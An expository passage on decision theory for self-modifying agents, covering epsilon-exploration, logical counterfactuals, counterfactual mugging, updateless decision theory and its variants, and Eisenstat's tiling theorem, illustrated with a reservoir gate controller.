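If an agent never learns about the actions it avoids, one remedy is to make it try them. Under *epsilon-exploration*, the agent takes a random action in a small fraction ε of its decisions. Garrabrant shows that in the five-and-ten problem, an agent that explores pseudorandomly learns to take the ten in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about other rounds. A convenient way to prevent this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. This is a softer form of the chicken rule.

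The most obvious problem with exploration is that some actions should never be tried. A controller that explores one evening in a thousand will eventually open every gate, including any that should stay shut.

Exploration can also mislead an agent, because it shows what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a random exploration, the interviewer may not predict the theft and it may go unpunished, so stealing looks profitable. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

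Garrabrant's version adds a predictor to the five-and-ten problem. The agent also receives a bonus of $100 times the probability that the predictor gave to its taking the five, and the predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. Neither knows when the agent will explore, so in any round the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes, and the ten always pays $5 more. The agent learns to take the ten and gets about $10 a round, whereas an agent that reliably took the five would get about $105. If the agent could rewrite itself before the predictor formed its beliefs, it would want to become one that takes the five. An agent that uses this remedy can therefore be reflectively unstable.

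Demski shows that the Löbian argument still works in Troll Bridge if the troll also treats exploration as a bad reason for crossing and blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore.

### Counterfactuals that are not conditionals

The arguments about the bridge work backwards from the assumption that the agent crosses to what must have made it cross. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contrasts this with causal models, in which one supposes an action by cutting the links to its causes and following only its effects. Nobody had a good equivalent for logic. The conjecture in the title was, roughly, that a consequence with a much shorter proof than its opposite is what would really happen. The counterexample shows that spurious consequences can also have short proofs.

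Soares and Fallenstein examine two other attempts to formalize such reasoning, one with graphs and one with proof searches. *Functional decision theory*, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, has the agent suppose that a mathematical function has a different output from its actual one. Schwarz complains that they don't explain how to compute probabilities under such an impossible supposition, and they acknowledge that this is the theory's main open question. He suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which could at least be true.

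In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) stops looking for one correct procedure and instead lets an agent have its own counterfactual beliefs, much as it has its own probabilities, provided they meet a few conditions. The basic one is that if the agent believes an action would have some result and then takes that action, the result has to follow. Experience can therefore refute the agent's beliefs about actions it takes, but a proof of B no longer forces it to expect a bad result from crossing.

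Demski argues, however, that a bookmaker can extract money from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. He therefore proposes that the two should agree in practice, without the agent computing one from the other. Suppose both expectations in Troll Bridge are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If PA proved B, the conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but the counterfactual one could stay at +10, and the agent might cross because crossing looked better. The troll wouldn't punish that, so the step from "B is provable" to B fails. Without that step there is no Löbian proof of B, so the conditional expectation stays at +10 and the bookmaker has no difference to exploit. Demski did not have a construction of such an agent.

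### Judging advice by the rewards it brings

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer describe a *boundedly rational inductive agent* that faces a series of decisions. In each round t, it picks an option, estimates the reward as eₜ, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Their theory assigns a reward only to the option the agent picks, so it avoids the question of what reward the other options would have given.

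The agent gets advice from *hypotheses*, which are efficient programs. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. The agent *rejects* the hypothesis in a round if hₜ is greater than eₜ, that is, if the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects to get. To *test* a hypothesis, the agent has to take the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests, of

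rₜ − hₜ.

The agent is rational in this sense if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the record of that hypothesis must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Neither condition is enough alone, since an agent could satisfy the first by always estimating 0 and the second by always estimating 1. Together they rule out the mistake in the five-and-ten problem. Scale the payoffs so that the ten pays 1 and the five pays 1/2, and consider the hypothesis "take the ten, which pays 1". Its prediction is correct in every test, so its record never falls below 0, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore 1 from some round on. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must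 approach 1, so it takes the ten in nearly every round. It can't dismiss the ten on the basis of a proof, because only tests that pay less than a hypothesis predicts count against that hypothesis.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if one option always gives at least some efficiently computable reward when the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify that option, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. In this section's first problem, the agent learns to take the certain 1/2, and in Newcomb's problem it learns to leave the open box. If PA is consistent, the theorem also covers a repeated version of the original Troll Bridge, because crossing always gives a reward of 10. The agent learns to cross regardless of what it can prove. By a similar theorem, if the agent can't predict an option's rewards, for example because they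 are remote digits of π, it learns to value the option at its average reward.

### An auction among hypotheses

Such an agent can be built as an auction:

1. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at 0 and receives a small allowance. In round n, hypothesis number i could receive 1/(n·i²).
2. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less.
3. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate.
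4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. If it bid 0.9 and the reward is 0.5, it loses 0.4.

The allowances to any one hypothesis add up to infinity, so a hypothesis that has lost its whole balance eventually gets another chance. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, that hypothesis must have lost all its allowances in tests, as coverage requires. But the total handed out grows slowly, reaching about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds. Because no balance goes below zero, the agent can have overestimated by at most about 0.012 per round on average.

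The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, always recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

A more common standard for learning agents is *regret*, or how much more another option would have paid than the one the agent chose. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this standard can favor an agent that receives less in a version of Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the agent picks the first option. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. An agent that always picks the first option gets 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while one that always picks the second gets only 1/4 but has no regret.

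The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent aims only at the current round's reward in each decision. The guarantees also don't fully determine how such agents will play against each other. Two of them can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can also settle near any other pattern of play that gives each more than it could secure alone.

For the controller, the tests are the main difficulty. If a hypothesis keeps promising a reward of 1 for opening every gate, and the agent expects less, coverage allows the agent to keep rejecting that advice only if it also tests the advice infinitely often by following it. The theory also assumes that the agent can learn from one round and choose again in the next, but the replacement, once installed, stays in charge permanently.

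## Can an agent use the logical facts it learns without its earlier self objecting?

An agent can correctly predict the consequences of all its actions and still act in a way its earlier self would object to. The usual example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing if not. The agent knows these rules from the start.

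Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45,

and being an agent that refuses is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying just costs $10. An agent that updates on the coin therefore refuses, whether it follows causal or evidential decision theory. If someone had offered it a device before the toss that would force it to pay, it would have given up to $45 for the device. It would choose to change its own way of deciding, so it isn't reflectively stable.

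We can replace the coin with a digit of π. Omega asks for $10 if the digit is odd and pays $100 if it is even, again only to an agent that would have paid the $10 had the digit been odd. To keep the game fair, Omega has the agent pick the digit's position at random before explaining the rules. To find out what the agent would have done, Omega runs the agent's program with the message "the digit is odd" as input.

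An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives each parity a probability of ½, so it again values paying at $45. Then it computes the digit, finds that it is odd, and refuses to pay. Its earlier self would have paid up to $45 to prevent this refusal. The $100 depended on the digit being even, which was never possible, but the earlier self couldn't tell which parity was impossible.

The reservoir controller could face the same problem without Omega. Suppose a flood model with fixed code and fixed inputs will show by evening which of two neighbouring valleys needs help. If the neighbouring valley needs help, its controller asks for ten units of storage. If the reservoir controller's own valley needs help, the neighbour offers a hundred units, but only if it has read the reservoir controller's code and found that it would have helped. At noon the reservoir controller prefers to be a program that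 helps, but if it sees in the evening that the neighbour needs help, it prefers to keep its storage.

Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* describes this as a change in what the agent cares about. Before the calculation, the agent trades off money in the odd case against money in the even case. Afterwards, it gives the even case no weight. The calculation therefore changes the agent's goals in effect, and the earlier agent has the same reason to prevent this as to prevent an edit to its utility function.

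### Choosing by the prior

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 as a way for an agent to avoid such conflicts. The agent asks which action it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered in advance that it might end up in this situation. Let σ be the agent's policy, which assigns an action to every observation it might make, and let E be an expected value computed from the agent's prior. When the agent observes o, UDT 1.0 chooses

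σ(o) = the action *a* that maximizes E(utility given that σ(o) = *a*).

The agent uses o only to identify which entry in the policy it is choosing, and doesn't update E on it. In counterfactual mugging, o is "Omega asks for $10", and the agent pays because the expected value is $45 for paying and $0 for refusing. It would have made the same comparison before the toss, so it gains nothing from the device that forces it to pay. The same is true for the digit of π if the agent keeps using the probabilities it had before computing the digit.

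The definition is circular because σ appears on both sides, but a program can handle this by referring to its own source code. The agent must also be uncertain about what it will do, as under evidential decision theory.

UDT 1.0 has trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, is told that this is its second turn, and chooses again. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.0 treats the turns as separate decisions because the observations differ. If its prior probability of choosing red on the other turn is q, it expects $5q from red and $10(1 − q) from green, so it picks red when q is above 2/3. It can end up with $5 merely because it expected itself to choose red. If the two turns had looked identical, one choice would have covered both, and it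 would have picked green.

Dai corrected this in 2010 with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once:

σ = the policy *s* that maximizes E(utility given that σ = *s*).

For the buttons, this method compares all four combinations and picks green both times. But it requires an enormous calculation in advance, which Demski and colleagues consider infeasible for a powerful agent. They proved that, under certain conditions, neither version strictly prefers to modify itself.

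An updateless agent can still act on what it observes. Its policy can be to open the gates when the water is high and close them when it is low. The prior determines only how it ranks policies.

### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

In many situations, the policy that looks best from the prior is the one that an updating agent would follow anyway. Demski and colleagues show when this happens with a 2025 variant of counterfactual mugging. The coin is now biased, and every bias is equally likely. Before the decisive toss, Omega shows the agent several demonstration tosses. If the chance of heads is h, paying is worth

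−10h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 110h

dollars, which is positive when h is below 10/11. What the agent should do with the demonstrations depends on how Omega decides whether to pay out after tails.

In Version A, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstrations it actually saw. UDT 1.1 then estimates the bias from the demonstrations and pays if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. With every bias equally likely at first, n heads in n tosses give the next toss a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads:

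| Demonstrations | Chance of heads | Expected gain from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 8 heads in 8 tosses | 9/10 | $1.00 |
| 9 heads in 9 tosses | 10/11 | $0 |
| 10 heads in 10 tosses | 11/12 | −$0.83 |

The agent has never updated its prior, but after ten heads it refuses, just as an agent would if it had updated on the demonstrations before committing.

In Version B, Omega considers every set of demonstrations the agent might have seen. After tails, it pays the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability of the demonstrations after which the agent would pay. Suppose there are ten demonstrations. The prior probability that all ten land heads is 1/11, so a policy of paying in that case adds 1/11 to the chance of getting $100 after tails. Tails has a prior probability of ½, so the policy adds about $4.55 to the expected payoff. The agent pays the $10 only if the coin lands heads an eleventh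 time. Eleven heads in a row has a prior probability of 1/12, so the expected cost is about $0.83. The agent should therefore pay even after ten heads. A similar calculation applies to any other demonstrations, so the agent acts as if the coin were fair.

So UDT acts on the demonstrations exactly when Omega does. More generally, we can divide the expected utility of a choice into branches, one for each thing the agent might have observed:

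E(utility given *a*) = Σ P(branch given *a*) × E(utility given *a* and branch).

If choosing *a* in this branch hardly affects the other branches or their probabilities, only this branch matters to the choice, and the agent acts as if it had updated. As Demski and colleagues put it, UDT behaves as if it had updated unless it thinks it has a good reason not to.

### Bound to a prior from before any thinking

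Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat computation in the same way. The agent would use whatever it has computed, except where someone's response depends on what the agent would have done if the computation had come out differently. But the prior would have to be the agent's beliefs from before it did the computing, and those beliefs may be terrible.

The early prices of a logical inductor can be almost anything, and no reasoning supports them. If they happen to give a 95% probability that the digit of π is odd, paying Omega has an expected value of −$4.50, and the agent refuses. If they give 40%, the expected value is $56, and the agent pays. A logical inductor normally recovers from bad early prices because traders profit by correcting them. An updateless agent that ranks policies by the first day's prices doesn't benefit from this correction unless those prices happen to favour a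 policy of using the later ones.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives an example of how a bad prior can control an agent's choices. Suppose the agent's prior includes a world ruled by lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update on evidence everywhere else. The agent lives on Earth and can see that there are no lizards. An updating agent would then ignore them, but UDT still weights their reward by its prior probability. If that probability is 1% and the reward is $10,000, the reward adds $100 to the policy's expected value under the prior, more than the $45 the agent would gain from a policy of paying Omega. So UDT refuses to pay Omega on Earth, because paying would forfeit the lizards' reward.

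Leaving such worlds out of the prior would narrow it, and an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in. One reader suggested that lizards who reward updating might be balanced by others who punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated how often the problem would arise, but doubted that everything would cancel out. He argues more broadly that people who say UDT "solves" counterfactual mugging are assuming that the prior contains the mugging and little else of importance.

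The same post describes a mugging that never ends. Omega comes every week and asks for $100. Each time it bases its request on the *same* digit of π. If the digit had been even, Omega would have come every week with $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid that week in the odd case. Each week's payment looks worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

from the prior. UDT never changes that prior, so if paying is right in the first week, it is right in every later week as well. After ten years the agent has handed over $52,000 on account of an even digit, which it has known for ten years to be odd.

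Several readers saw nothing wrong with this, since a long series of payments is much like a single mugging with higher stakes. Demski acknowledged that the story mainly persuades people who already share the intuition, and came to think the lizard example made the point better. The weekly payments are a good deal if the prior is trustworthy. The lizard example shows what happens when it isn't, and a reasoner that has barely begun to compute has little reason to trust its prior.

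### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on a logically updateless agent, argued in 2024 that an agent cannot have all the benefits of both information and commitment. The agent can benefit from Omega's offer only if its action doesn't depend on the digit, but it has to use the digit to answer a quiz question about it. If the agent knew in advance that it would meet only Omega and a quizmaster, it could easily commit to using the digit for the quiz and ignoring it otherwise. But an agent usually doesn't know which situations it will face or which facts will matter in them.

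Soto argues that an agent can't escape the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If the rule for deciding what to use depends on all the information, other agents can predict how the information will affect it, and the agent loses the benefit of commitment. If the rule doesn't depend on the information, the agent has in effect committed itself beforehand, and the quality of the commitment depends on how much it knew then.

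He thinks this matters most when agents deal with each other, as in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash, but if the other driver knows she is waiting, he will go straight and she will have to swerve. She would do better to commit to going straight before she learns anything about him. He has the same incentive, and if both commit early because each expects the other to swerve, they crash. Even thinking about what the other driver will do can weaken her position, since she may discover that he has already committed, so both drivers have a reason to commit before they have thought much.

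Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so the information can't hurt it. Soto agreed that an updateless policy can make later actions depend on later information, and said he had caricatured updateless agents as scared of learning. But he thought the trade-off remained, because the prior has to determine *which* actions will depend on *which* information before the agent has had the thoughts that might show this to be a mistake. Agents with different priors may also make incompatible commitments.

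Yudkowsky's reply works for an agent with a good prior, but it doesn't help one whose prior comes from the first few moments of computation, because that prior also determines how the agent will respond to everything it learns later.

Another reader proposed that an agent update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent pays Omega when the coin is physical and refuses when it is a digit of π. It never has a reason to avoid thinking. The reader accepted that it would lose some money in logical muggings, which he expected to be rare, and that it might sometimes want to bind itself by other means, such as building another agent. Soto doubted that the line between computation and observation is sharp, and thought that bargaining between agents could often resemble a logical mugging. The proposal allows unrestricted learning but gives up reflective stability with respect to logical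 facts.

### A small early reasoner

Other proposals keep some of the commitment. The simplest is to think for a short, fixed time, choose a program that looks good given one's beliefs at that point, and let that program make all later decisions. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, another post by Demski, noted that this could handle two opposite cases. If someone offers a bet on a digit of π, the best program computes the digit before betting. If Omega offers its usual deal, the best program pays regardless. The chosen program can learn any logical fact it has time to compute, but the agent can't use what it learns to reconsider the choice of program.

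Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, develops a version in which a logical inductor's prices from an early day select a policy for a later one. Because the early prices are based on less knowledge, they can reflect connections that more knowledge would hide. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is slower than the agent, so the agent can run it and see its prediction. An agent that does this takes both boxes whatever it finds. The predictor can work this out by general reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty. If the agent instead decides early in its deliberation to take only the closed box, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, the predictor fills it.

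In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski points out that deciding early in the slow-predictor case benefits the agent in the situation it is actually in. In counterfactual mugging, deciding early benefits only another possible self, which the agent no longer believes is real, and whether the deal is good depends on the prior. He suspects that the two cases need separate mechanisms, because an agent can recognize a better strategy in the slow-predictor case without weighing one possible world against another.

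The weakness of early selection is that nobody knows how early to select. Suppose Omega picks a random number of about 100 digits, asks for $10 if the number is composite, and pays $100 if it is prime. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of a prime is above 1/11.

- With no testing, the chance is about 1 in 230, so the agent should refuse.
- If the number turns out not to be divisible by any prime below a million, the chance rises to about 1 in 9, so the agent should pay.
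- A full test settles the question, after which the agent knows too much to be a suitable partner for the deal.

Demski uses the example of a prime number to argue that no clear line separates knowing too little from knowing too much. One reader suggested starting from an even earlier state of the inductor, but that requires a reason to trust its beliefs at that point.

The commenter who suggested choosing a program early had already modelled a logical mugging with agents that search for proofs, and found a further difficulty. In this model, the agent searches only short proofs, while the predictor searches proofs of medium length, which are long enough to simulate the agent. Determining whether the digit is odd or even takes a long proof. In the even case, the predictor pays out if it proves the sentence "if the digit is odd, the agent pays". The agent adds up its payoffs in the odd and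 even cases and takes the action with the highest total it can prove.

1. There is a short proof that paying leads to the reward in the even case, because the predictor can simulate the agent.
2. The agent would refuse only if it proved a higher total for refusing. For that proof to be correct, the predictor would have to pay out to an agent that refuses.
3. The predictor would then have proved "if the digit is odd, the agent pays". By simulating the agent, it could also prove that the agent doesn't pay.
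4. Together these give a medium-length proof that the digit is even. This contradicts the assumption that settling the digit takes a long proof, so the agent pays.

The agent reaches the right decision, but it can't work out what would happen if it refused, because it can't prove that the digit is hard to compute. As far as it knows, there may be a medium-length proof that the digit is even, in which case "if the digit is odd, the agent pays" is trivially provable and the predictor rewards everyone. Demski replied that a logical inductor could become confident from experience, without a proof, that a digit is hard to compute. The commenter agreed that this might be right and proposed early selection on that assumption.

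The size of belief states is also a problem. A policy for an agent that thinks must specify what to do in each belief state the agent might reach. But a sentence that lists all of a logical inductor's prices is much longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far, so the early prices don't cover it. *Predictable Exploration* suggests making policies about only a few key beliefs, but offers no rule for choosing them. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished construction by Eisenstat that extends the prices to such long sentences, so that the inductor's changes of belief can be treated as Bayesian updates. This gives UDT something to use as an observation, but it doesn't improve the early beliefs.

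In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski himself calls early selection "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight. He later argued in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that UDT also lacks the tools to coordinate several agents, and suggested that this problem is connected to its trouble with logical uncertainty. In Chicken, for example, an early reasoner that is wrong about the other driver will choose the wrong policy, and its later self may not correct it.

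### Thin priors

Benson-Tilsen asks for a better prior rather than a better moment to choose. A finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and then uses to set up all its later computations is what he calls a *small* prior. It is probably stable, but only in a trivial way, since all one can say about the agent is that it does whatever looked best at one moment. A *thin* prior would be a lasting world model that the agent could go on consulting and refining. It would have to meet these conditions:

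- Computing it more precisely doesn't add logical facts to it. However long the agent works on its prior, a digit that it didn't know at the start keeps a probability of about ½.
- It knows the consequences of policies, such as that Omega rewards agents that pay.
- The agent can still learn from computations. It can ask what the prior implies *given* that a certain program outputs 1, and its policy can use the program's output as an input.

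A controller with such a prior could run the flood model in the evening and use the result to set its own gates. But when it ranked policies, it would still give weight to the case where the model pointed to its own valley, so it would still help its neighbour. It could accept any information, but it would not change the weights it uses to compare policies.

A logical inductor doesn't provide this kind of prior because its traders learn logical facts without being told them. Once a trader has had time to compute Omega's digit, the price of "the digit is odd" moves from about 50 cents to near $1 or zero. One can't then sensibly recover what the inductor would have believed if the computation had come out the other way.

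Making every unknown output a fair coin toss is not enough either. That prior would stay thin, but it would make Omega's prediction independent of the agent's policy. Paying would then appear to cost $10 in the odd case and gain nothing in the even one, so the agent would refuse. The prior has to encode what Omega's program does with the agent's program while leaving the digit uncertain, even though both are logical facts.

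Benson-Tilsen allows the prior to have some logical facts built in. The agent can't then be mugged using those facts, but this causes no instability because no later self learns them. He doesn't show how to construct such a prior, and suspects that what counts as a good thin prior may depend partly on human judgement, in which case mathematics alone would not settle the question.

### Revising the prior with an open mind

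Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), start from a different kind of ignorance, in which an agent has committed itself before some possibility occurred to it. Its prior then gives that possibility no probability, and careful reasoning from the prior can't make up for this. They propose that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should work out what prior it should have had at the beginning, by its present standards. It should then follow the policy that is best under this revised prior, without conditioning the prior on what it has observed.

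Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. Alice loses nothing if only the predictor swerves, 1 if only she swerves, and 10 if they crash. At first she knows only of normal predictors, who swerve if they foresee that she will keep going whatever they do, so she commits to keeping going. Then the predictor keeps going, and it occurs to her that some predictors may be crazy and never swerve.

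Suppose that by her revised prior, the predictor is crazy with probability c. The two policies compare as follows:

| Policy when the predictor keeps going | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps going | 0 | −10 | −10c |
| Alice swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice swerves if c is above 1/10. An agent that updated on the predictor's move would swerve whatever c was, because otherwise it would crash. Alice still takes into account the normal predictor who would have swerved, so she is updateless about the move but still open to the new hypothesis.

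A normal predictor can take advantage of this. If he foresees that the thought of crazy predictors will make Alice swerve, he can keep going to make her think of them. She could protect herself by refusing to revise her policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit her, but then she crashes if the predictor really is crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can in general both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer following the best policy. They leave open how to treat logical facts. An agent that learns a digit of π was already aware that the digit might be odd, so their rule doesn't require it to revise anything.

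Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* extends the idea to ordinary learning. Let P₀ be the agent's first prior and Pₙ the result of updating it on everything learned by time n. Under a condition he calls *eventual learning*, the agent at time t follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit. If f grows slowly, the agent uses old beliefs to rank policies but eventually gives up each belief that evidence has overturned.

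Suppose f(t) is t/10, rounded down, and the agent learns in the first week that Omega's digit is odd. This fact enters its prior in the tenth week, so the agent pays Omega $900 over nine weeks and then stops. If Omega used a fresh digit every week, the agent would keep paying, because each week's prior would be older than that week's digit. It would forget the lizards in the same way.

The drawback is that the agent's earlier self objects. Under the first week's prior, every payment from the tenth week onwards is still worth $4,950, so the agent would pay to prevent its later self from stopping. Demski raises this objection through an imaginary critic. He answers that an agent with a broad and foolish prior would probably modify itself anyway, and that people who design a prior are uncertain which prior is correct, so they would want the agent to learn this too. This gives the designers a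 good reason to prefer eventual learning, but it gives the agent's earlier self a reason to accept it only if that self already distrusts its own prior.

### Letting the possibilities bargain

Demski also considers letting the possible worlds bargain with each other instead of adding up their payoffs. Suppose Omega will come five times about the same digit and the agent starts with $500. One standard way to model a fair bargain, the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the *product* of what the parties gain. If both sides would get nothing without a deal, the options are:

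| Times the agent pays | Money if odd | Money if even | Product (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas an agent that maximized expected money would pay all five times. In the odd case, the agent gives up some money for the sake of the even case, but not everything.

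*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, makes this a definite proposal. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and uses the policy an updating agent would follow as its baseline. It then looks for the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that baseline.

In his example, an AI thinks humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and it will soon find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making whatever humans turn out to value is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50. UDT therefore learns what humans value and acts on it.

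The result changes if each hypothesis also fully values what happens in the world where the other is true. Demski calls these hypotheses *nosy neighbours*, and one could plausibly work by counting puppies in mathematical descriptions of other worlds. Always making rainbows is now worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, or 100 on average. Making what humans actually value is still worth 95, so UDT always makes rainbows, even after learning that humans value puppies.

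Geometric UDT keeps its starting policy of making what humans value. More rainbows across the two worlds would mean fewer puppies, so neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, and the agent has no reason to change its policy. One reader thought that UDT was right here, since both hypotheses agree that it doesn't matter which world one is in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that he wants a policy that does well by people's true values, whichever they are, and not only on average over the values they consider possible.

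The proposal lets the agent learn anything and prevents it from sacrificing one hypothesis entirely to another. But if two hypotheses have exactly opposite goals, their gains can never both be positive, so the agent has no reason to make improvements that would benefit all the other hypotheses. Demski expects such pairs to be common when an agent considers a very broad range of goals.

Whether the agent pays Omega also depends heavily on the starting point. The table assumed that the agent would get nothing in either case without a deal. Geometric UDT instead starts from what an updating agent would do, which is to refuse and keep the $500. Any payment then leaves the agent in the odd case worse off than having no deal. Unless the agent in the even case can offer something in return, it never pays, though its earlier self would still pay to change that.

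## Which theorems show an agent choosing to keep its own decision rule?

Counterfactual mugging and the lizard world are single cases in which an earlier self would or wouldn't want to change how a later self decides. A tiling theorem shows that an agent has nothing to gain by changing how it will decide in any decision problem that meets the theorem's conditions. Sam Eisenstat proved such a theorem for an agent whose beliefs come from a logical inductor, and Demski and colleagues proved several for updateless agents in 2025. The proofs are short, so each theorem's value depends mostly on its conditions.

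### An agent that compares itself with a timetable

Eisenstat's agent chooses action 0 or 1 on every turn, forever. Its utility is a computable function of the whole sequence of actions, and a long enough opening stretch determines it to any desired precision. For the reservoir controller, 1 could mean opening a certain gate for the next hour and 0 could mean leaving it shut, with later hours contributing less and less to the utility.

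On turn n, the agent estimates the utility of a sequence made up of its past actions, then a 0, then whatever it will do afterwards. It makes the same estimate with a 1 in place of the 0, and takes the action with the higher estimate. The agent doesn't know its later actions, which appear in the calculation only as the output of its own program, as the Vingean principle requires.

Each turn leaves less of the utility undecided. If the turns have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, only 1/1,024 of the total weight remains after ten turns. Any two ways of continuing would eventually be almost equally good, so proving that the agent's own way is nearly the best would be trivial. Eisenstat therefore rescales the utility on every turn, which in this example means multiplying differences by 1,024 after ten turns.

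Let B be an efficient program that writes out a series of actions in advance, such as a fixed timetable for the gate. The theorem states that, for a fixed number of turns k,

Eₙ(utility if I follow B for k turns, then decide as usual) ≲ Eₙ(utility if I decide as usual throughout),

where ≲ means that any amount by which the left side is larger shrinks to zero as n grows. So the agent eventually sees no benefit in handing the gate over to the timetable for k hours.

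The main assumption is that, in the limit, the agent expects the same utility from "whatever I choose next" as from the better of the two specific actions. This must hold even after B has chosen the actions for up to k consecutive turns. The approximations must also improve at a rate that an efficient program can bound.

The proof is by induction on the number of turns. A stands for a turn on which the agent decides, and B for a turn on which it follows the timetable. After the turns shown, the agent always decides for itself.

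1. A is at least as good as B. By the assumption, the agent values its own choice as highly as the better of 0 and 1, and the timetable's action is one of those.
2. AA is at least as good as BB. After one turn of B, the agent will again value its own choice at least as highly as the timetable's. A logical inductor's expectation today matches what it expects to expect later, so the agent already expects BA to be at least as good as BB. By line 1, AA is at least as good as BA.
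3. AAA is at least as good as BBB. As before, BBA is at least as good as BBB, and by line 2, AAA is at least as good as BBA.

Each further turn adds another line.

### The receding island

The induction works only for a fixed number of turns, k. Each line relies on approximate equalities that take time to become accurate, and some may take much longer than others. If k grew with n, every day would add new equalities, and they might never all be accurate enough on the same day.

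In a parable about this problem, a swimmer wants to reach an island that keeps receding. She firmly believes that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but she stays on the shore because she doesn't fully trust herself to keep swimming at each stroke rather than decide, for some unknown reason, to drown. The island stands for a plan that keeps getting longer, and continuing to swim stands for a simple program that would carry it out. Even slight doubts stop her. If she is 99% sure of each stroke and the doubts are independent, she is only about 37% sure of making a hundred in a row.

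The theorem also covers only programs that choose their actions blindly. In the proof, the agent has to replace "B's next k actions" with an explicit list of zeros and ones, which it can't write in advance if B looks at the water level or if B's actions depend on the inductor's own future prices. The controller therefore won't swap its judgement for a fixed timetable, but the theorem doesn't cover the replacement that reads the gauges and searches further ahead. An agent that can assess only programs it can simulate in full avoids most of what makes tiling difficult.

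Predictors cause a different problem. The environment in Eisenstat's theorem is a formula that takes a sequence of actions and returns a utility. This helps the agent learn, because it can put an action it didn't take into the formula and compute the result. The agent takes the ten dollars in the five-and-ten problem and learns to cross Troll Bridge. But any prediction in the formula stays the same when the agent puts in a different action, so the agent learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The formula also can't represent the mugging with a digit of π. The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude the problems in which agents most often want to rewrite themselves.

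Using conditional probabilities instead of a formula would allow predictors again, but the estimates would be unstable. Suppose the agent takes the timetable's action only 1% of the time. Three such actions in a row have a probability of about one in a million. The agent divides by that probability to get the expected utility given those actions, so an error of one in a million before the division becomes an error of 1 after it.

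The main assumption can also fail, for example in an environment that simulates the agent, gives a reward of 0 for the action the agent actually takes, and would have given 1 for the other. The option "whatever I choose next" is then worth 0. But if the agent can't predict its own choice, each specific action has an even chance of being the one it doesn't take, so each looks worth 1/2. The agent also has a reason to modify itself if the environment keeps simulating the old program.

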